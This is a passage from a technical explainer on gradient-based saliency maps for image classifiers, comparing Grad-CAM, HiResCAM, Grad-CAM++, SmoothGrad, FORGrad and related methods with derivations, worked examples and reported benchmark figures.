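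| Network | HiResCAM at the last convolutional layer | Grad-CAM at the same layer |
|---|---|---|
| Global average pooling, then one fully connected layer (ResNet, GoogLeNet, DenseNet) | guaranteed | same map, also guaranteed |
| One fully connected layer without global average pooling | guaranteed | not guaranteed |
| Several fully connected layers (VGG16, AlexNet) | not guaranteed | not guaranteed |

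Neither method has the guarantee at earlier layers. With several fully connected layers, HiResCAM still describes the score exactly around the current activations, apart from a constant from the biases. That description fails once a change in the feature maps turns a ReLU in those layers on or off.

The guarantee also applies only to the map's cells, not to the image's pixels. Draelos and Carin consider enlarging the map acceptable because convolutional networks normally preserve spatial relationships. But the grass around the dog may contribute to the activation of a cell over the dog's ear, and the proof doesn't establish how much.

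### HiResCAM and Grad-CAM compared

Draelos and Carin measured the difference on everyday photographs, using versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without global average pooling. They took each cell's contribution to the score as the correct answer. HiResCAM computes this same quantity, so its error was zero for every class. Grad-CAM's average error ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes.

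Grad-CAM nevertheless matched the outlines of the objects slightly better. On ResNet-34, its mean overlap with the annotated objects was 31.8%, against 29.1% for HiResCAM. On DenseNet-121, the figures were 29.4% and 28.9%. Crowd workers compared 250 pairs of maps and, for most classes, judged the Grad-CAM maps to be larger, smoother and more focused on the object. Grad-CAM's maps thus looked more plausible, even though it computed the contributions incorrectly. Draelos and Carin suggest that averaging gives too much weight to a few feature maps that happen to cover more of the object.

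Grad-CAM maps can mislead in medical imaging. For two lung abnormalities in chest CT scans, HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, while Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM map might mistakenly conclude that the network relied on the wrong organ and reject it. These are selected examples, so they show that the error can occur but not how often.

### Why Grad-CAM fails at earlier layers

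Grad-CAM's maps stop being useful when it is applied to earlier layers, even though the feature maps there are larger and so could show more detail. Sylvestre-Alvise Rebuffi, Ruth Fong and colleagues explain why in *There and Back Again*, using a framework that covers several saliency methods.

The framework starts from how training changes a network. A convolutional layer uses the same weights at every position, so the gradient of the loss with respect to its weights is a sum over positions:

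$$\frac{dL}{dW} = \sum_u g_u\,x_u^\top.$$

Here $x_u$ is the input patch under the filter at position $u$, and $g_u$ is the gradient at the layer's output at the same position. The first step, extraction, takes the term for each position separately. The second step, aggregation, turns each term into one number.

To apply this between layers, Rebuffi and colleagues imagine an extra layer that leaves its input unchanged. If this layer multiplies every feature map by 1, its term at each position is $g_u \odot x_u$, the gradient times the activation. Summing this over channels gives the HiResCAM formula. If the layer instead adds a bias of 0, the term is $g_u$, and taking the largest magnitude over channels gives the 2013 rule for raw gradient maps.

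Their own method, NormGrad, uses the size of the whole term. For an imaginary convolution with 1 × 1 filters, this is

$$M_u = \lVert g_u\rVert\,\lVert x_u\rVert.$$

NormGrad's scores are lengths, which are never negative, so they cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. A selective version keeps only the positive products of gradient and activation before computing their length.

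Grad-CAM fits this framework only when the gradients are the same at every position, as they are before global average pooling. At other layers, it averages $g_u$ over positions first, so the class can affect the saliency map only through one weight per feature map. For example, if an early feature map responds equally to a cat on the left and a dog on the right, it contributes equally to the saliency map at both positions, whichever class is being explained.

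| Class | Gradients | Grad-CAM | Gradient times activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2, −1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 2, −1 |
| Dog | −1, 2 | 0.5, 0.5 | −1, 2 |

Grad-CAM gives the same map for both classes, although the gradients separate them clearly. In a late layer, some feature maps respond mainly to cats and others to dogs, so different weights are enough to separate the animals, but in an early layer most features respond to edges or textures that both animals share.

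Two results from Rebuffi and colleagues support this explanation. They trained simple classifiers on the features at different depths, and the classifiers' accuracy increased with depth. They also tested how often each map's highest value fell on an object of the right class. On ResNet50, Grad-CAM succeeded 90.3% of the time at the last convolutional layer, but at most other layers it did worse than always pointing to the centre of the image, which succeeds 69.6% of the time. Methods that skip the averaging declined less at earlier layers.

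Earlier layers can still add some detail if the method keeps the gradients separate. On ResNet50, gradient times activation scored 90.2% at its best single layer and 91.2% with a weighted combination of layers. The gain was larger on VGG16 for small objects in crowded images, from 74.5% to 77.4%. These tests use object annotations, so they measure plausibility.

### Grad-CAM++

Grad-CAM can also give too little weight to features that cover a small area. Suppose three feature maps with 80 cells each respond to different parts of an object, and the gradient is 1 wherever a cell is active and 0 elsewhere. If the maps have 15, 4 and 2 active cells, their weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smallest part almost disappears from the saliency map. The same can happen when a photograph contains several objects of one class that activate different feature maps.

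Aditya Chattopadhyay, Anirban Sarkar and colleagues proposed a different weight in *Grad-CAM++*. They keep only the positive gradients and give each cell its own coefficient $\alpha^k_{ij}$:

$$w_k = \sum_{i,j}\alpha^k_{ij}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\frac{\partial Y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Bigr).$$

$Y$ is a smooth, increasing function of the class score. To find the coefficients, they start from the CAM equation, which requires the weighted feature maps to add up to the output. They then insert the new weights and leave out the ReLU:

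$$Y = \sum_k\Bigl(\sum_{a,b}\alpha^k_{ab}\frac{\partial Y}{\partial A^k_{ab}}\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}\Bigr).$$

Differentiating with respect to one activation gives, in their derivation,

$$\frac{\partial Y}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \sum_{a,b}\alpha^k_{ab}\frac{\partial Y}{\partial A^k_{ab}} + \alpha^k_{ij}\,\frac{\partial^2 Y}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2}\sum_{a,b}A^k_{ab}.$$

Differentiating again and solving for the coefficient gives

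$$\alpha^k_{ij} = \frac{\dfrac{\partial^2 Y}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2}}{2\,\dfrac{\partial^2 Y}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2} + \dfrac{\partial^3 Y}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^3}\displaystyle\sum_{a,b}A^k_{ab}}.$$

Second and third derivatives are normally expensive, but choosing $Y = e^{S}$ avoids computing them. Let $g = \partial S/\partial A^k_{ij}$. If the layers above the feature maps use only ReLUs and linear operations, the second derivative of $S$ is zero wherever it exists. Each further derivative of $e^S$ then just adds another factor of $g$:

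$$\frac{\partial Y}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = e^S g,\qquad \frac{\partial^2 Y}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2} = e^S g^2,\qquad \frac{\partial^3 Y}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^3} = e^S g^3.$$

The factor $e^S$ cancels in the coefficient, which becomes

$$\alpha^k_{ij} = \frac{g^2}{2g^2 + g^3\sum_{a,b}A^k_{ab}} = \frac{1}{2 + g\sum_{a,b}A^k_{ab}},$$

or 0 where $g$ is 0. One backward pass provides every $g$, so it is enough for the whole method. The weights $w_k$ still contain a common factor of $e^S$, which has no effect once software rescales the map.

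Two feature maps with four cells each show the effect. All gradients of the class score are 1.

| | Feature map 1 | Feature map 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 1, 2, 3, 0 | 2, 0, 0, 0 |
| Sum of activations | 6 | 2 |
| Coefficient $\alpha$ | 1/(2 + 6) = 1/8 | 1/(2 + 2) = 1/4 |
| Grad-CAM++ weight, without $e^S$ | 4 × 1/8 = 0.5 | 4 × 1/4 = 1 |
| Grad-CAM weight | 1 | 1 |

Grad-CAM gives the two maps equal weight, while Grad-CAM++ gives the second map, whose activity is concentrated in one cell, twice the weight of the first.

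### Does the derivation hold?

The coefficients in this example do not satisfy the equation they are supposed to solve. With the factor $e^S$ restored, the weighted feature maps add up to $(0.5\cdot 6 + 1\cdot 2)\,e^S = 5e^S$ instead of $e^S$.

Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, trace such failures to several errors. Each class has only one equation but an unknown for every cell, so infinitely many sets of coefficients satisfy it. The derivation gets one set by treating the coefficients as constants during differentiation, although they depend on the activations. They compare this to solving $\alpha x = x^2$ by differentiating both sides, which gives $\alpha = 2x$ instead of the correct $\alpha = x$. The first derivative also omits terms that involve pairs of different cells.

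The exponential is also an arbitrary choice. Using $e^{2S}$ would be equally legitimate, but it would change the coefficients in the example to 1/14 and 1/6, so the second feature map would get 2.33 times the weight of the first instead of twice the weight.

Lerma and Lucas also examined how the formula behaves in practice, since it could work well despite its faulty derivation. In the last convolutional layer of VGG16, the gradients are so small that $g\sum A$ is usually close to zero. For one image, most of its values lay between −0.2 and 0.15, so most of the coefficients were close to 1/2. They found the same pattern across 10,000 images. If the gradients in the worked example were 0.01 instead of 1, the coefficients would be 0.485 and 0.495, and the two feature maps would get almost the same weight.

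With every coefficient near 1/2, the weight is approximately half the sum of the positive gradients. Grad-CAM++ then reduces to Grad-CAM with the negative gradients set to zero before averaging, a variant that Lerma and Lucas call Grad-CAM+.

They compared the three methods on 4,219 images that VGG16 classified correctly with a probability above 0.5. They multiplied each image by its map to darken low-scoring areas, then measured the network's probability for the correct class. The table gives the geometric mean of the ratio of these probabilities.

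| Comparison | Maps from class scores | Maps from probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ against Grad-CAM | 1.24 | 1.27 |
| Grad-CAM+ against Grad-CAM | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Grad-CAM++ against Grad-CAM+ | 1.06 | 1.01 |

Removing negative gradients accounts for nearly all the improvement in maps computed from probabilities. In maps computed from class scores, the usual choice, the coefficients still add about 6%. "Practically equivalent" is therefore a fair description for probabilities but slightly too strong for class scores.

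Chattopadhyay and colleagues had already shown that the restriction to positive gradients matters. In a similar test on VGG16, masking the image lowered the class probability by an average of 19.53% for Grad-CAM++ and 28.54% for Grad-CAM. Allowing negative gradients in Grad-CAM++ raised its average drop to 32.43%.

Numerical instability may have contributed to that poor result. Lerma and Lucas found coefficients as extreme as −1,398,101, which occur when $g\sum A$ is close to −2. Activations cannot be negative after a ReLU, so this happens only when the gradient is negative. Standard Grad-CAM++ discards negative gradients, so it is unaffected, but the unrestricted version multiplies them by the extreme coefficients.

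Discarding negative gradients can make the map for one class highlight objects of another, a problem these tests do not measure. Suppose one feature map responds to the heads of both cats and dogs and has a weight of 1 for "cat", while another responds only to dogs and has a weight of −1. Grad-CAM gives $1$ at a cat's position and $1 - 1 = 0$ at a dog's. With only positive gradients, both positions get the same value, so the "cat" map highlights the dog too.

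### Second derivatives at the input

The higher derivatives in Grad-CAM++ come from the exponential it applies to the class score. A ReLU network's class score is piecewise linear, so its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, is zero almost everywhere. A second-order Taylor expansion of the score therefore adds nothing to the first-order one, whether the inputs are pixels or feature maps.

The training loss is different because the softmax and the logarithm are curved. Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, derive its Hessian exactly. Let the columns of $W$ be the gradients of the class scores with respect to the pixels, $p$ the vector of probabilities and $y$ the vector that is 1 for the explained class and 0 elsewhere. The gradient of the loss is $W(p-y)$. Within a linear region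 $W$ is constant, so only $p$ changes with the image, and differentiating again gives

$$H = W\bigl(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\bigr)W^\top = \sum_i p_i\,(w_i - \bar w)(w_i - \bar w)^\top,$$

where $w_i$ is the gradient of class $i$'s score and $\bar w = \sum_i p_i w_i$. The second form shows that $H$ is the covariance of the class gradients, weighted by probability. The loss curves most in directions where the probable classes respond differently.

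To turn this into a map, Singla and colleagues look for the change $\Delta$ to the image that would raise the loss most, with a penalty on large changes:

$$\max_\Delta\; g^\top\Delta + \tfrac12\Delta^\top H\Delta - \lambda\lVert\Delta\rVert^2.$$

In this formula, $g$ is the gradient of the loss. The map shows the size of $\Delta$ at each pixel. Without the Hessian term, the best change is proportional to $g$ and gives an ordinary gradient map of the loss. With the Hessian term, the best change is proportional to $(2\lambda I - H)^{-1}g$, provided that $\lambda$ is more than half of the Hessian's largest eigenvalue.

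If $g$ is an eigenvector of the Hessian, the Hessian term changes only the length of $\Delta$, which makes no difference to the map. Singla and colleagues prove that $g$ is nearly an eigenvector when there are many classes and the network is almost certain of one of them, with the remaining probability spread evenly over the others. In this limit, one direction dominates the Hessian, and the gradient points along it.

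With two classes, it is exactly true at any level of confidence. The formula simplifies to

$$H = p_1p_2\,(w_1-w_2)(w_1-w_2)^\top, \qquad g = -p_2\,(w_1-w_2).$$

In the small network, the class gradients are $(5,-4)$ and $(5,-1)$, and the first class has a probability of about 0.62. The gradient of the loss is about $(0, 1.13)$, and the Hessian's only nonzero entry is about 2.1, for pixel 2. Both versions of the map assign all the saliency to pixel 2 and none to pixel 1.

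Singla and colleagues compared maps with and without the Hessian on 1,000 ImageNet images, using ResNet-50. The two kinds of map were almost the same when the network was confident and differed substantially when it was not. The pattern was similar for SE-ResNet-50, which adds smooth sigmoid functions.

They conjecture that the second-order maps are more faithful for uncertain predictions. A second-order approximation describes the loss better close to the image, as long as no ReLU switches on or off. But they judged the maps only by appearance, so the difference at low confidence is not evidence that either map is better. A separate penalty that favours maps with many zeros visibly removed background noise, with or without the Hessian.

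### SmoothGrad as a series

SmoothGrad never calculates a second derivative, but Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, express its result in terms of higher derivatives. For a single input, let $M(x)$ be the derivative of the class score and $\varepsilon$ normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. A Taylor expansion gives

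$$M(x+\varepsilon) = M(x) + \varepsilon M'(x) + \tfrac12\varepsilon^2M''(x) + \dots$$

Positive and negative noise are equally likely, so the terms with odd powers of $\varepsilon$ average to zero. The average over many noisy copies is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\,[M(x+\varepsilon)] = M(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}M''(x) + \frac{\sigma^4}{8}M''''(x) + \dots$$

The first term is the raw gradient, and the next contains the third derivative of the score. The same approach works for VarGrad, which takes the variance of the noisy gradients instead of their average. Its series begins with $\sigma^2M'(x)^2$ and doesn't contain the gradient itself, because adding a constant to every gradient leaves the variance unchanged.

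SmoothGrad smooths the gradient, because averaging a function over normally distributed noise is Gaussian smoothing by definition. Seo and colleagues conclude otherwise because they find no smoothing term in the series, but the series is an expansion of this Gaussian smoothing. Its second term lowers sharp peaks of the gradient, where $M''$ is negative, and raises troughs, where $M''$ is positive.

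More seriously, the series requires a smooth function. In a ReLU network, all the higher derivatives are zero almost everywhere, so the series reduces to the raw gradient. But SmoothGrad can differ from the raw gradient, as it does in the saturation example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. At $x = 2$ every term of the series is zero, but with $\sigma = 1$, about 16% of the noisy copies fall below 1, where the derivative is 1, so SmoothGrad gives about 0.16.

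Seo and colleagues acknowledge that most networks are only piecewise smooth, but argue that a smooth function can approximate a network as closely as desired. However, two functions can have nearly equal values and very different higher derivatives. For ReLU networks, it is more accurate to describe SmoothGrad as an average of the gradients in the linear regions where the noisy inputs fall, weighted by how often they fall in each.

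They also suggest that higher derivatives may be related to good explanations, since SmoothGrad and VarGrad maps look better than raw gradients. They do not test this, because calculating the terms directly is impractical for images.

### Which methods need one pass

The table shows how much computation one map takes. A backward pass to the last convolutional layer takes much less computation than one to the pixels because it skips almost all the convolutions.

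| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| CAM | 1 | none, since it reads the weights of the last layer |
| Grad-CAM, HiResCAM, NormGrad | 1 | 1, down to the chosen layer |
| Grad-CAM++ with the exponential | 1 | 1, down to the chosen layer |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 1 | 2, one with true gradients and one with the modified rule |
| Grad-CAM++ with the softmax | 1 | generally 1 per class |
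| Full Hessian of the loss | 1 | 1 per class |
| SmoothGrad with 50 samples | 50 | 50 |

Chattopadhyay and colleagues say that one backward pass is also enough when $Y$ is the softmax probability. This is true if the class gradients can be read directly from the weights, as in a network that ends in one fully connected layer, but VGG16 needs a separate pass for each class. The second derivative of the probability contains $\sum_i p_i g_i^2$, where $g_i$ is the gradient of class $i$'s score at a cell, and a single backward pass can sum the gradients of many classes but not their squares.

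Computing the Hessian of the loss requires the gradients of all the class scores for the same reason, or 1,000 backward passes on ImageNet. Singla and colleagues report that fully decomposing the Hessian takes about 4.2 seconds per image for ResNet-50 on a GTX 1080 Ti. Software can also multiply the Hessian by a vector without storing the matrix, using about as much computation as one gradient, but finding the best $\Delta$ this way takes repeated multiplications.

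## Why raw gradient maps look noisy

A raw gradient map usually looks grainy, with high and low scores alternating between neighbouring pixels and isolated bright points scattered over the background. The backward pass involves no randomness and computes the derivative exactly, apart from rounding errors, so this apparent noise must come from the network.

That doesn't settle whether the grain means anything. Take a score that depends on a single pixel:

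$$S(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$$

Suppose the score depends on a pixel's value $x$ as $f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$. At $x = 0$ the derivative is $1 + 10 = 11$, so the linear formula predicts that raising the pixel by 0.1 will raise the score by 1.1. The score actually rises by only about 0.095. The sine term barely changes the score, but it dominates the derivative because differentiating a wave multiplies its amplitude by its frequency. The value 11 is therefore accurate for extremely small changes but badly wrong for larger ones.

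Some researchers treat the grain in raw gradient maps as noise and filter it out. Others think it accurately reflects how sharply the network responds to small details, which a smoother map would hide.

### Strides and pooling

Part of the grain comes from the way convolutional networks shrink their feature maps. A layer with stride 2 moves its filter two pixels at a time. In one dimension, a filter with three weights of 1 gives the outputs

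$$y_1 = x_1 + x_2 + x_3,\quad y_2 = x_3 + x_4 + x_5,\quad y_3 = x_5 + x_6 + x_7,\ \dots$$

If the score is the sum of these outputs, the derivatives for the first five pixels are 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, because pixels 3 and 5 fall under two positions of the filter and the others under one. In two dimensions, the same arrangement gives some pixels four times the derivative of others. A filter with four weights would avoid the alternation, because every pixel away from the edge would fall under two positions.

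The derivatives 1, 1, 2, 1, 2 are correct, since brightening pixel 3 adds twice as much to the score as brightening pixel 2. But the pattern depends only on the filter's grid, so it stays where it is if the object in the image moves one pixel to the right.

Max pooling also adds grain because it sends the whole derivative to the largest cell in each block and zero to the others. Suppose a block of four cells holds 0.70, 0.69, 0.20 and 0.10, and the derivative from the next layer is 4. Max pooling sends back 4, 0, 0, 0, whereas average pooling sends back 1, 1, 1, 1. If the second cell rose by 0.02, it would become the maximum and receive the whole derivative.

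Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) measured these effects in *Saliency Strikes Back* with a Fourier transform, which splits a map into waves. Low frequencies describe broad shapes, and high frequencies describe changes between neighbouring pixels. They first found that gradient maps contain more high frequencies than maps from occlusion or RISE. This comparison can't show that the gradients are wrong, because occlusion's large grey patches and RISE's coarse masks produce smooth maps whatever the network does.

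In layer-by-layer measurements of ResNet50, the gradient's high-frequency content jumped at each step of the backward pass where the network changes resolution and stayed about level in between. An untrained ResNet50 had nearly the same profile, so training did not create the jumps. Replacing max pooling with average pooling reduced them.

The ResNet50 comparison also replaced strided convolutions. VGG16 has none, so it isolates the effect of pooling better. Its gradient also gained high frequencies at every max pooling layer and lost them at average pooling layers. Moving the pooling window one cell at a time instead of two also reduced the grain, but increasing the step from two cells to four made little difference.

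### Filtering the gradient

Muzellec and colleagues propose a correction called FORGrad, which computes the gradient as usual, removes all frequencies above a cut-off and converts the rest back into a map. Methods that multiply the gradient by the image do so after the filtering. The filter adds almost no computation. Producing 100 raw gradient maps for ResNet50 took 0.89 seconds with it and 0.78 seconds without it, compared with 626 seconds for RISE.

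The cut-off differs for each combination of network and method. It can range from 0, which removes everything, to 224, which leaves the gradient unchanged. The procedure tries a range of values on 1,280 ImageNet images and keeps the one with the highest average insertion score minus deletion score. The insertion score measures how quickly the network's output recovers as pixels are added to a blank image in order of their importance in the map. The deletion score measures how much of the output remains as pixels are removed in the same order, so lower is better. For gradient times input on ResNet50, the best cut-off was 10.

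The table gives the difference between the two scores on another 1,280 images, all for ResNet50.

| Method | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.31 | – |
| RISE | 0.41 | – |

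A filtered raw gradient map still scores below an ordinary Grad-CAM map. On a vision transformer, which has no max pooling, filtering raised the raw gradient's score only from 0.09 to 0.10. This is consistent with pooling causing much of the noise.

The improvement is less impressive than it looks because the filter's cut-off was chosen using the same score that measures the result, although on different images. When missing pixels were filled with random noise, all of the raw gradient's gain came from insertion, which rose from 0.27 to 0.37. Its deletion score got slightly worse, from 0.08 to 0.09. Insertion probably improved partly because a network recognizes a connected patch of an object more easily than the same number of scattered pixels.

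Muzellec and colleagues checked whether the combined score favours smooth maps in general. They scored a smooth blob at a random position and a second map with the blob's pixels scattered over the image. The blob scored −0.018 and the scattered map 0.041, so smoothness alone isn't enough for a high score. A blob at the centre would have been a stricter test, since the subject of a photograph is usually there.

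The filter did not improve a second score, which measures the correlation between the map and the effect of removing random groups of pixels. The raw gradient scored 0.40 before filtering and 0.39 after. Muzellec and colleagues attribute this to a bias in the score, and their control supports this explanation. The scattered pixels, which contained no information about the network, scored 0.31, while the random blob scored 0.14.

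Their most relevant evidence comes from an experiment that doesn't depend on pixel removal, in which they changed images by various amounts and compared the network's output with the linear formula's prediction. Filtered gradients predicted the output almost as well as unfiltered ones, and better than shuffled gradients, random noise or a gradient of zero. They conclude that the high frequencies are uninformative. The unfiltered gradient is exact by definition for an infinitely small change, so this conclusion can apply only to larger changes like those in the experiment.

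### Gradients that change from one input to the next

A second group of explanations concerns the function the network computes. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied how the gradient changes with the input. They first computed the derivative of untrained ReLU networks at 256 evenly spaced inputs. Each network had one input, one output and 200 units in each hidden layer.

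With one hidden layer, the derivative followed a random walk, because it is the sum of the active units' weights and changes by one weight whenever a unit switches on. Nearby inputs therefore have similar derivatives. With 24 layers, the derivatives looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

The proof counts paths through the network. Suppose that each input activates half the units in every layer and that any two inputs have a quarter of the units active in common. Of all the paths through $L$ layers, a fraction $2^{-L}$ is active for one input and $4^{-L}$ for both. The weights are random, so the contributions of different paths are uncorrelated, and only the shared paths make the two gradients similar. Their correlation is

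$$\frac{4^{-L}}{2^{-L}} = 2^{-L},$$

which is about 0.001 for ten layers. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, slow the decline. Without batch normalization the correlation becomes $(3/4)^L$, or about 0.06 for ten layers, and with it the correlation falls only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{L}$. Balduzzi and colleagues found the same difference between untrained convolutional networks with and without skip connections on CIFAR-10 images.

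This result explains why the map can change completely after a small change to the image, but it doesn't explain the noise within a single map. The correlation is between gradients at different inputs, not at neighbouring pixels. A linear classifier has the same gradient for every image, so the correlation is perfect, but its weights can still look like random noise. The proof also applies only to untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect the effect to weaken during training.

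### Sharp functions and grainy maps

In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) try to connect two kinds of frequency. One describes how quickly the map changes from pixel to pixel. The other describes how sharply the network's output changes as the pixel values change, like the ripple in the one-pixel example. Their theorem states that the high-frequency part of the map mirrors that of the output when neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, as they are in photographs.

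The proof approximates a trained network as a weighted sum of comparisons with its training images $x_i$:

$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\,k(x, x_i).$$

For ReLU networks, the comparison function $k$, known as the neural tangent kernel, closely resembles $e^{-|x-x_i|}$, which has a sharp peak where the two inputs are equal. Along a row of pixels, the difference in brightness between the image being explained and a training image passes through zero at some point. The slope of a sharp peak changes sign abruptly there, so the map's values jump from one pixel to the next, whereas a rounded peak would make them change gradually.

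One step in this argument is doubtful. The proof applies $k$ to the difference at one pixel at a time, but a kernel normally compares whole images. If it uses the ordinary Euclidean distance, its derivative with respect to pixel $p$ is

$$\frac{\partial k}{\partial x_p} = -k\,\frac{\Delta_p}{\lVert\Delta\rVert},$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two images. Within one map, only $\Delta_p$ varies from pixel to pixel, and it is as smooth as the images themselves. The jump appears if the kernel adds up absolute differences pixel by pixel instead. The proof also considers just one training image. The experiments are therefore better support for the theory than the theorem is.

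To measure grain, Mehrpanah and colleagues define the expected frequency of a map,

$$\mathrm{EF} = \int \omega\,\mathcal{P}(\omega)\,d\omega,$$

where $\mathcal{P}(\omega)$ is the share of the map's power at frequency $\omega$. A map with 80% of its power at frequency 10 and 20% at frequency 100 has an expected frequency of 28. They first replace the pixel scores with values based on their ranks, so a few extreme scores can't dominate the result.

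They then trained convolutional networks with a smoothed version of the ReLU,

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\bigl(1 + e^{\beta z}\bigr).$$

The slope of this function rises gradually from 0 to 1. Most of the rise happens between −3 and 3 when $\beta = 1$, and between −0.3 and 0.3 when $\beta = 10$. As $\beta$ grows, the function approaches the ordinary ReLU. The networks classified Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, at two resolutions. Training stopped at a fixed validation accuracy for each dataset, between 60% and 80%, so that the networks being compared performed about equally well.

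The average expected frequency across ten random starts rose with $\beta$ in all four settings. In one comparison on Imagenette, raw gradient maps had an expected frequency, in the paper's units, of 0.390 for a ReLU network and 0.202 for a network with $\beta = 0.9$. The saliency method was the same for both, so the difference came from the networks.

Mehrpanah and colleagues go further and interpret grain as a sign that the network relies on high frequencies for its predictions. When they trained networks for about 200 epochs without the accuracy limit, the smoother ones ended with lower validation accuracy, which they attribute to a reduced ability to learn fine detail. But they note that standard weight initialization suits ReLUs better, which could also lower the accuracy of smoother networks. Removing high frequencies from the test images and measuring the loss of accuracy would test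 this reliance more directly.

Results in the appendix to *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* complicate both accounts. Varying the depth of trained networks hardly changed the frequencies in their maps, so the decorrelation with depth probably isn't the main cause of the grain. Batch normalization made the maps much grainier, and skip connections made them slightly grainier. In a vision transformer, a smoother activation function gave slightly higher expected frequencies than the ReLU, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

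Another explanation, from Kim and colleagues, is that networks don't filter out irrelevant features during the forward pass. This could explain why the background gets scores at all, but by itself it doesn't explain why neighbouring pixels get such different scores.

### The explanation gap

If the grain truly describes the network, a method that smooths it away describes something else. Mehrpanah and colleagues call the smoother function behind such a map a surrogate $\tilde f$, and define the explanation gap as the squared difference between the two gradients across the data:

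$$\mathcal{G}(f,\tilde f) = \int \lVert\nabla f(x) - \nabla\tilde f(x)\rVert^2\,dx.$$

SmoothGrad is the clearest case. Averaging the gradient over noisy inputs gives the same result as averaging the function first and then taking its gradient:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla f(x+\varepsilon)\bigr] = \nabla\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x+\varepsilon)\bigr].$$

SmoothGrad thus gives the exact gradient of a blurred network. In the one-pixel example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 removes almost all of the ripple and gives a derivative of 1. That value describes the effect of a visible change much better than 11 does, but it isn't the derivative of the original score.

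For most methods nobody can write down the surrogate, so Mehrpanah and colleagues use the absolute change in expected frequency as a substitute for the gap. The table gives their values for an Imagenette network with ReLUs, the same network with smoothed ReLUs, and a pretrained ResNet50.

| Method | Gap, ReLU network | Gap, smoothed ReLUs ($\beta = 0.9$) | Gap, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 |
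| SmoothGrad | 0.104 | 0.005 | 0.017 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.010 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.009 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.090 | 0.000 | 0.031 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.097 | 0.025 | 0.130 |

The fall in SmoothGrad's gap from 0.104 to 0.005 makes sense because blurring barely changes an already smooth function. But the gap has serious flaws as a general measure of faithfulness. Flipping a map from left to right leaves its expected frequency unchanged, so a map that highlights the wrong side of the image can have a gap of zero. Guided backpropagation had a gap of 0.000 on the smoothed network, even though it discards every negative signal during the backward pass. The raw gradient's gap is zero by definition, so the measure can't be used to test the raw gradient.

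The measure shows how much fine detail a method adds or removes. Whether that counts against the method depends on whether the user cares about tiny changes to the image or larger ones, such as covering part of an object.

### Adversarial training

Training also affects how noisy a network's gradient maps look. In adversarial training, the network learns to correctly classify altered images instead of the originals. For each training image, an attack searches for the change of at most $\epsilon$ per pixel that increases the loss most.

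A linear approximation shows why this should produce cleaner gradients. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss, the attack can shift every pixel in whichever direction increases the loss, so the largest possible increase is

$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\epsilon} g^\top\delta = \epsilon\sum_i |g_i|.$$

If all 150,528 inputs of a colour image have derivatives of size 0.001, the attack with $\epsilon = 1/255$ raises the loss by about 0.59. If one input has a derivative of 1 and the rest have derivatives of 0, the attack raises it by only 0.004. Adversarial training therefore penalizes large numbers of small derivatives spread over the image. The formula doesn't depend on where the derivatives are, so it explains why the maps have fewer high scores, but not why those scores form connected shapes.

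Dipkamal Bhusal, Md Tanvirul Alam and Nidhi Rastogi examined the effect in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*. They also added a smoothing block after the network's first convolutional or residual block. The smoothing block blurs each feature map with a small Gaussian filter, recombines the blurred maps using learned weights and adds the result to the originals. The filter also blurs derivatives that pass back through this branch. The method resembles FORGrad, but its map is the exact gradient of the network that makes the predictions.

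They motivate the block with a network of one unit, $f(x) = H(w^\top x)$. Its gradient is $H'(w^\top x)\,w$, so the map $M$ can change between two images by at most

$$\lVert M(x') - M(x)\rVert \le \sup|H''|\;\lVert w\rVert^2\,\lVert x'-x\rVert.$$

For the smoothed ReLU, the largest value of $H''$ is $\beta/4$, so the bound grows with $\beta$. The ordinary ReLU has no finite bound because its slope jumps from 0 to 1. Like the work on shattered gradients, this analysis concerns how maps differ between images. In this model every map is a multiple of $w$, so any graininess within a map comes from $w$.

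The table compares raw gradient maps on three datasets. Each cell lists values for ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with smoothing, in that order. All map measurements use 1,000 images that the three networks classify correctly.

| Measure | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 89.9 / 79.9 / 80.3 | 90.9 / 80.5 / 80.8 | 96.3 / 70.8 / 66.6 |
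| Sparsity (higher = fewer pixels hold the total) | 0.54 / 0.74 / 0.73 | 0.49 / 0.68 / 0.67 | 0.51 / 0.53 / 0.54 |
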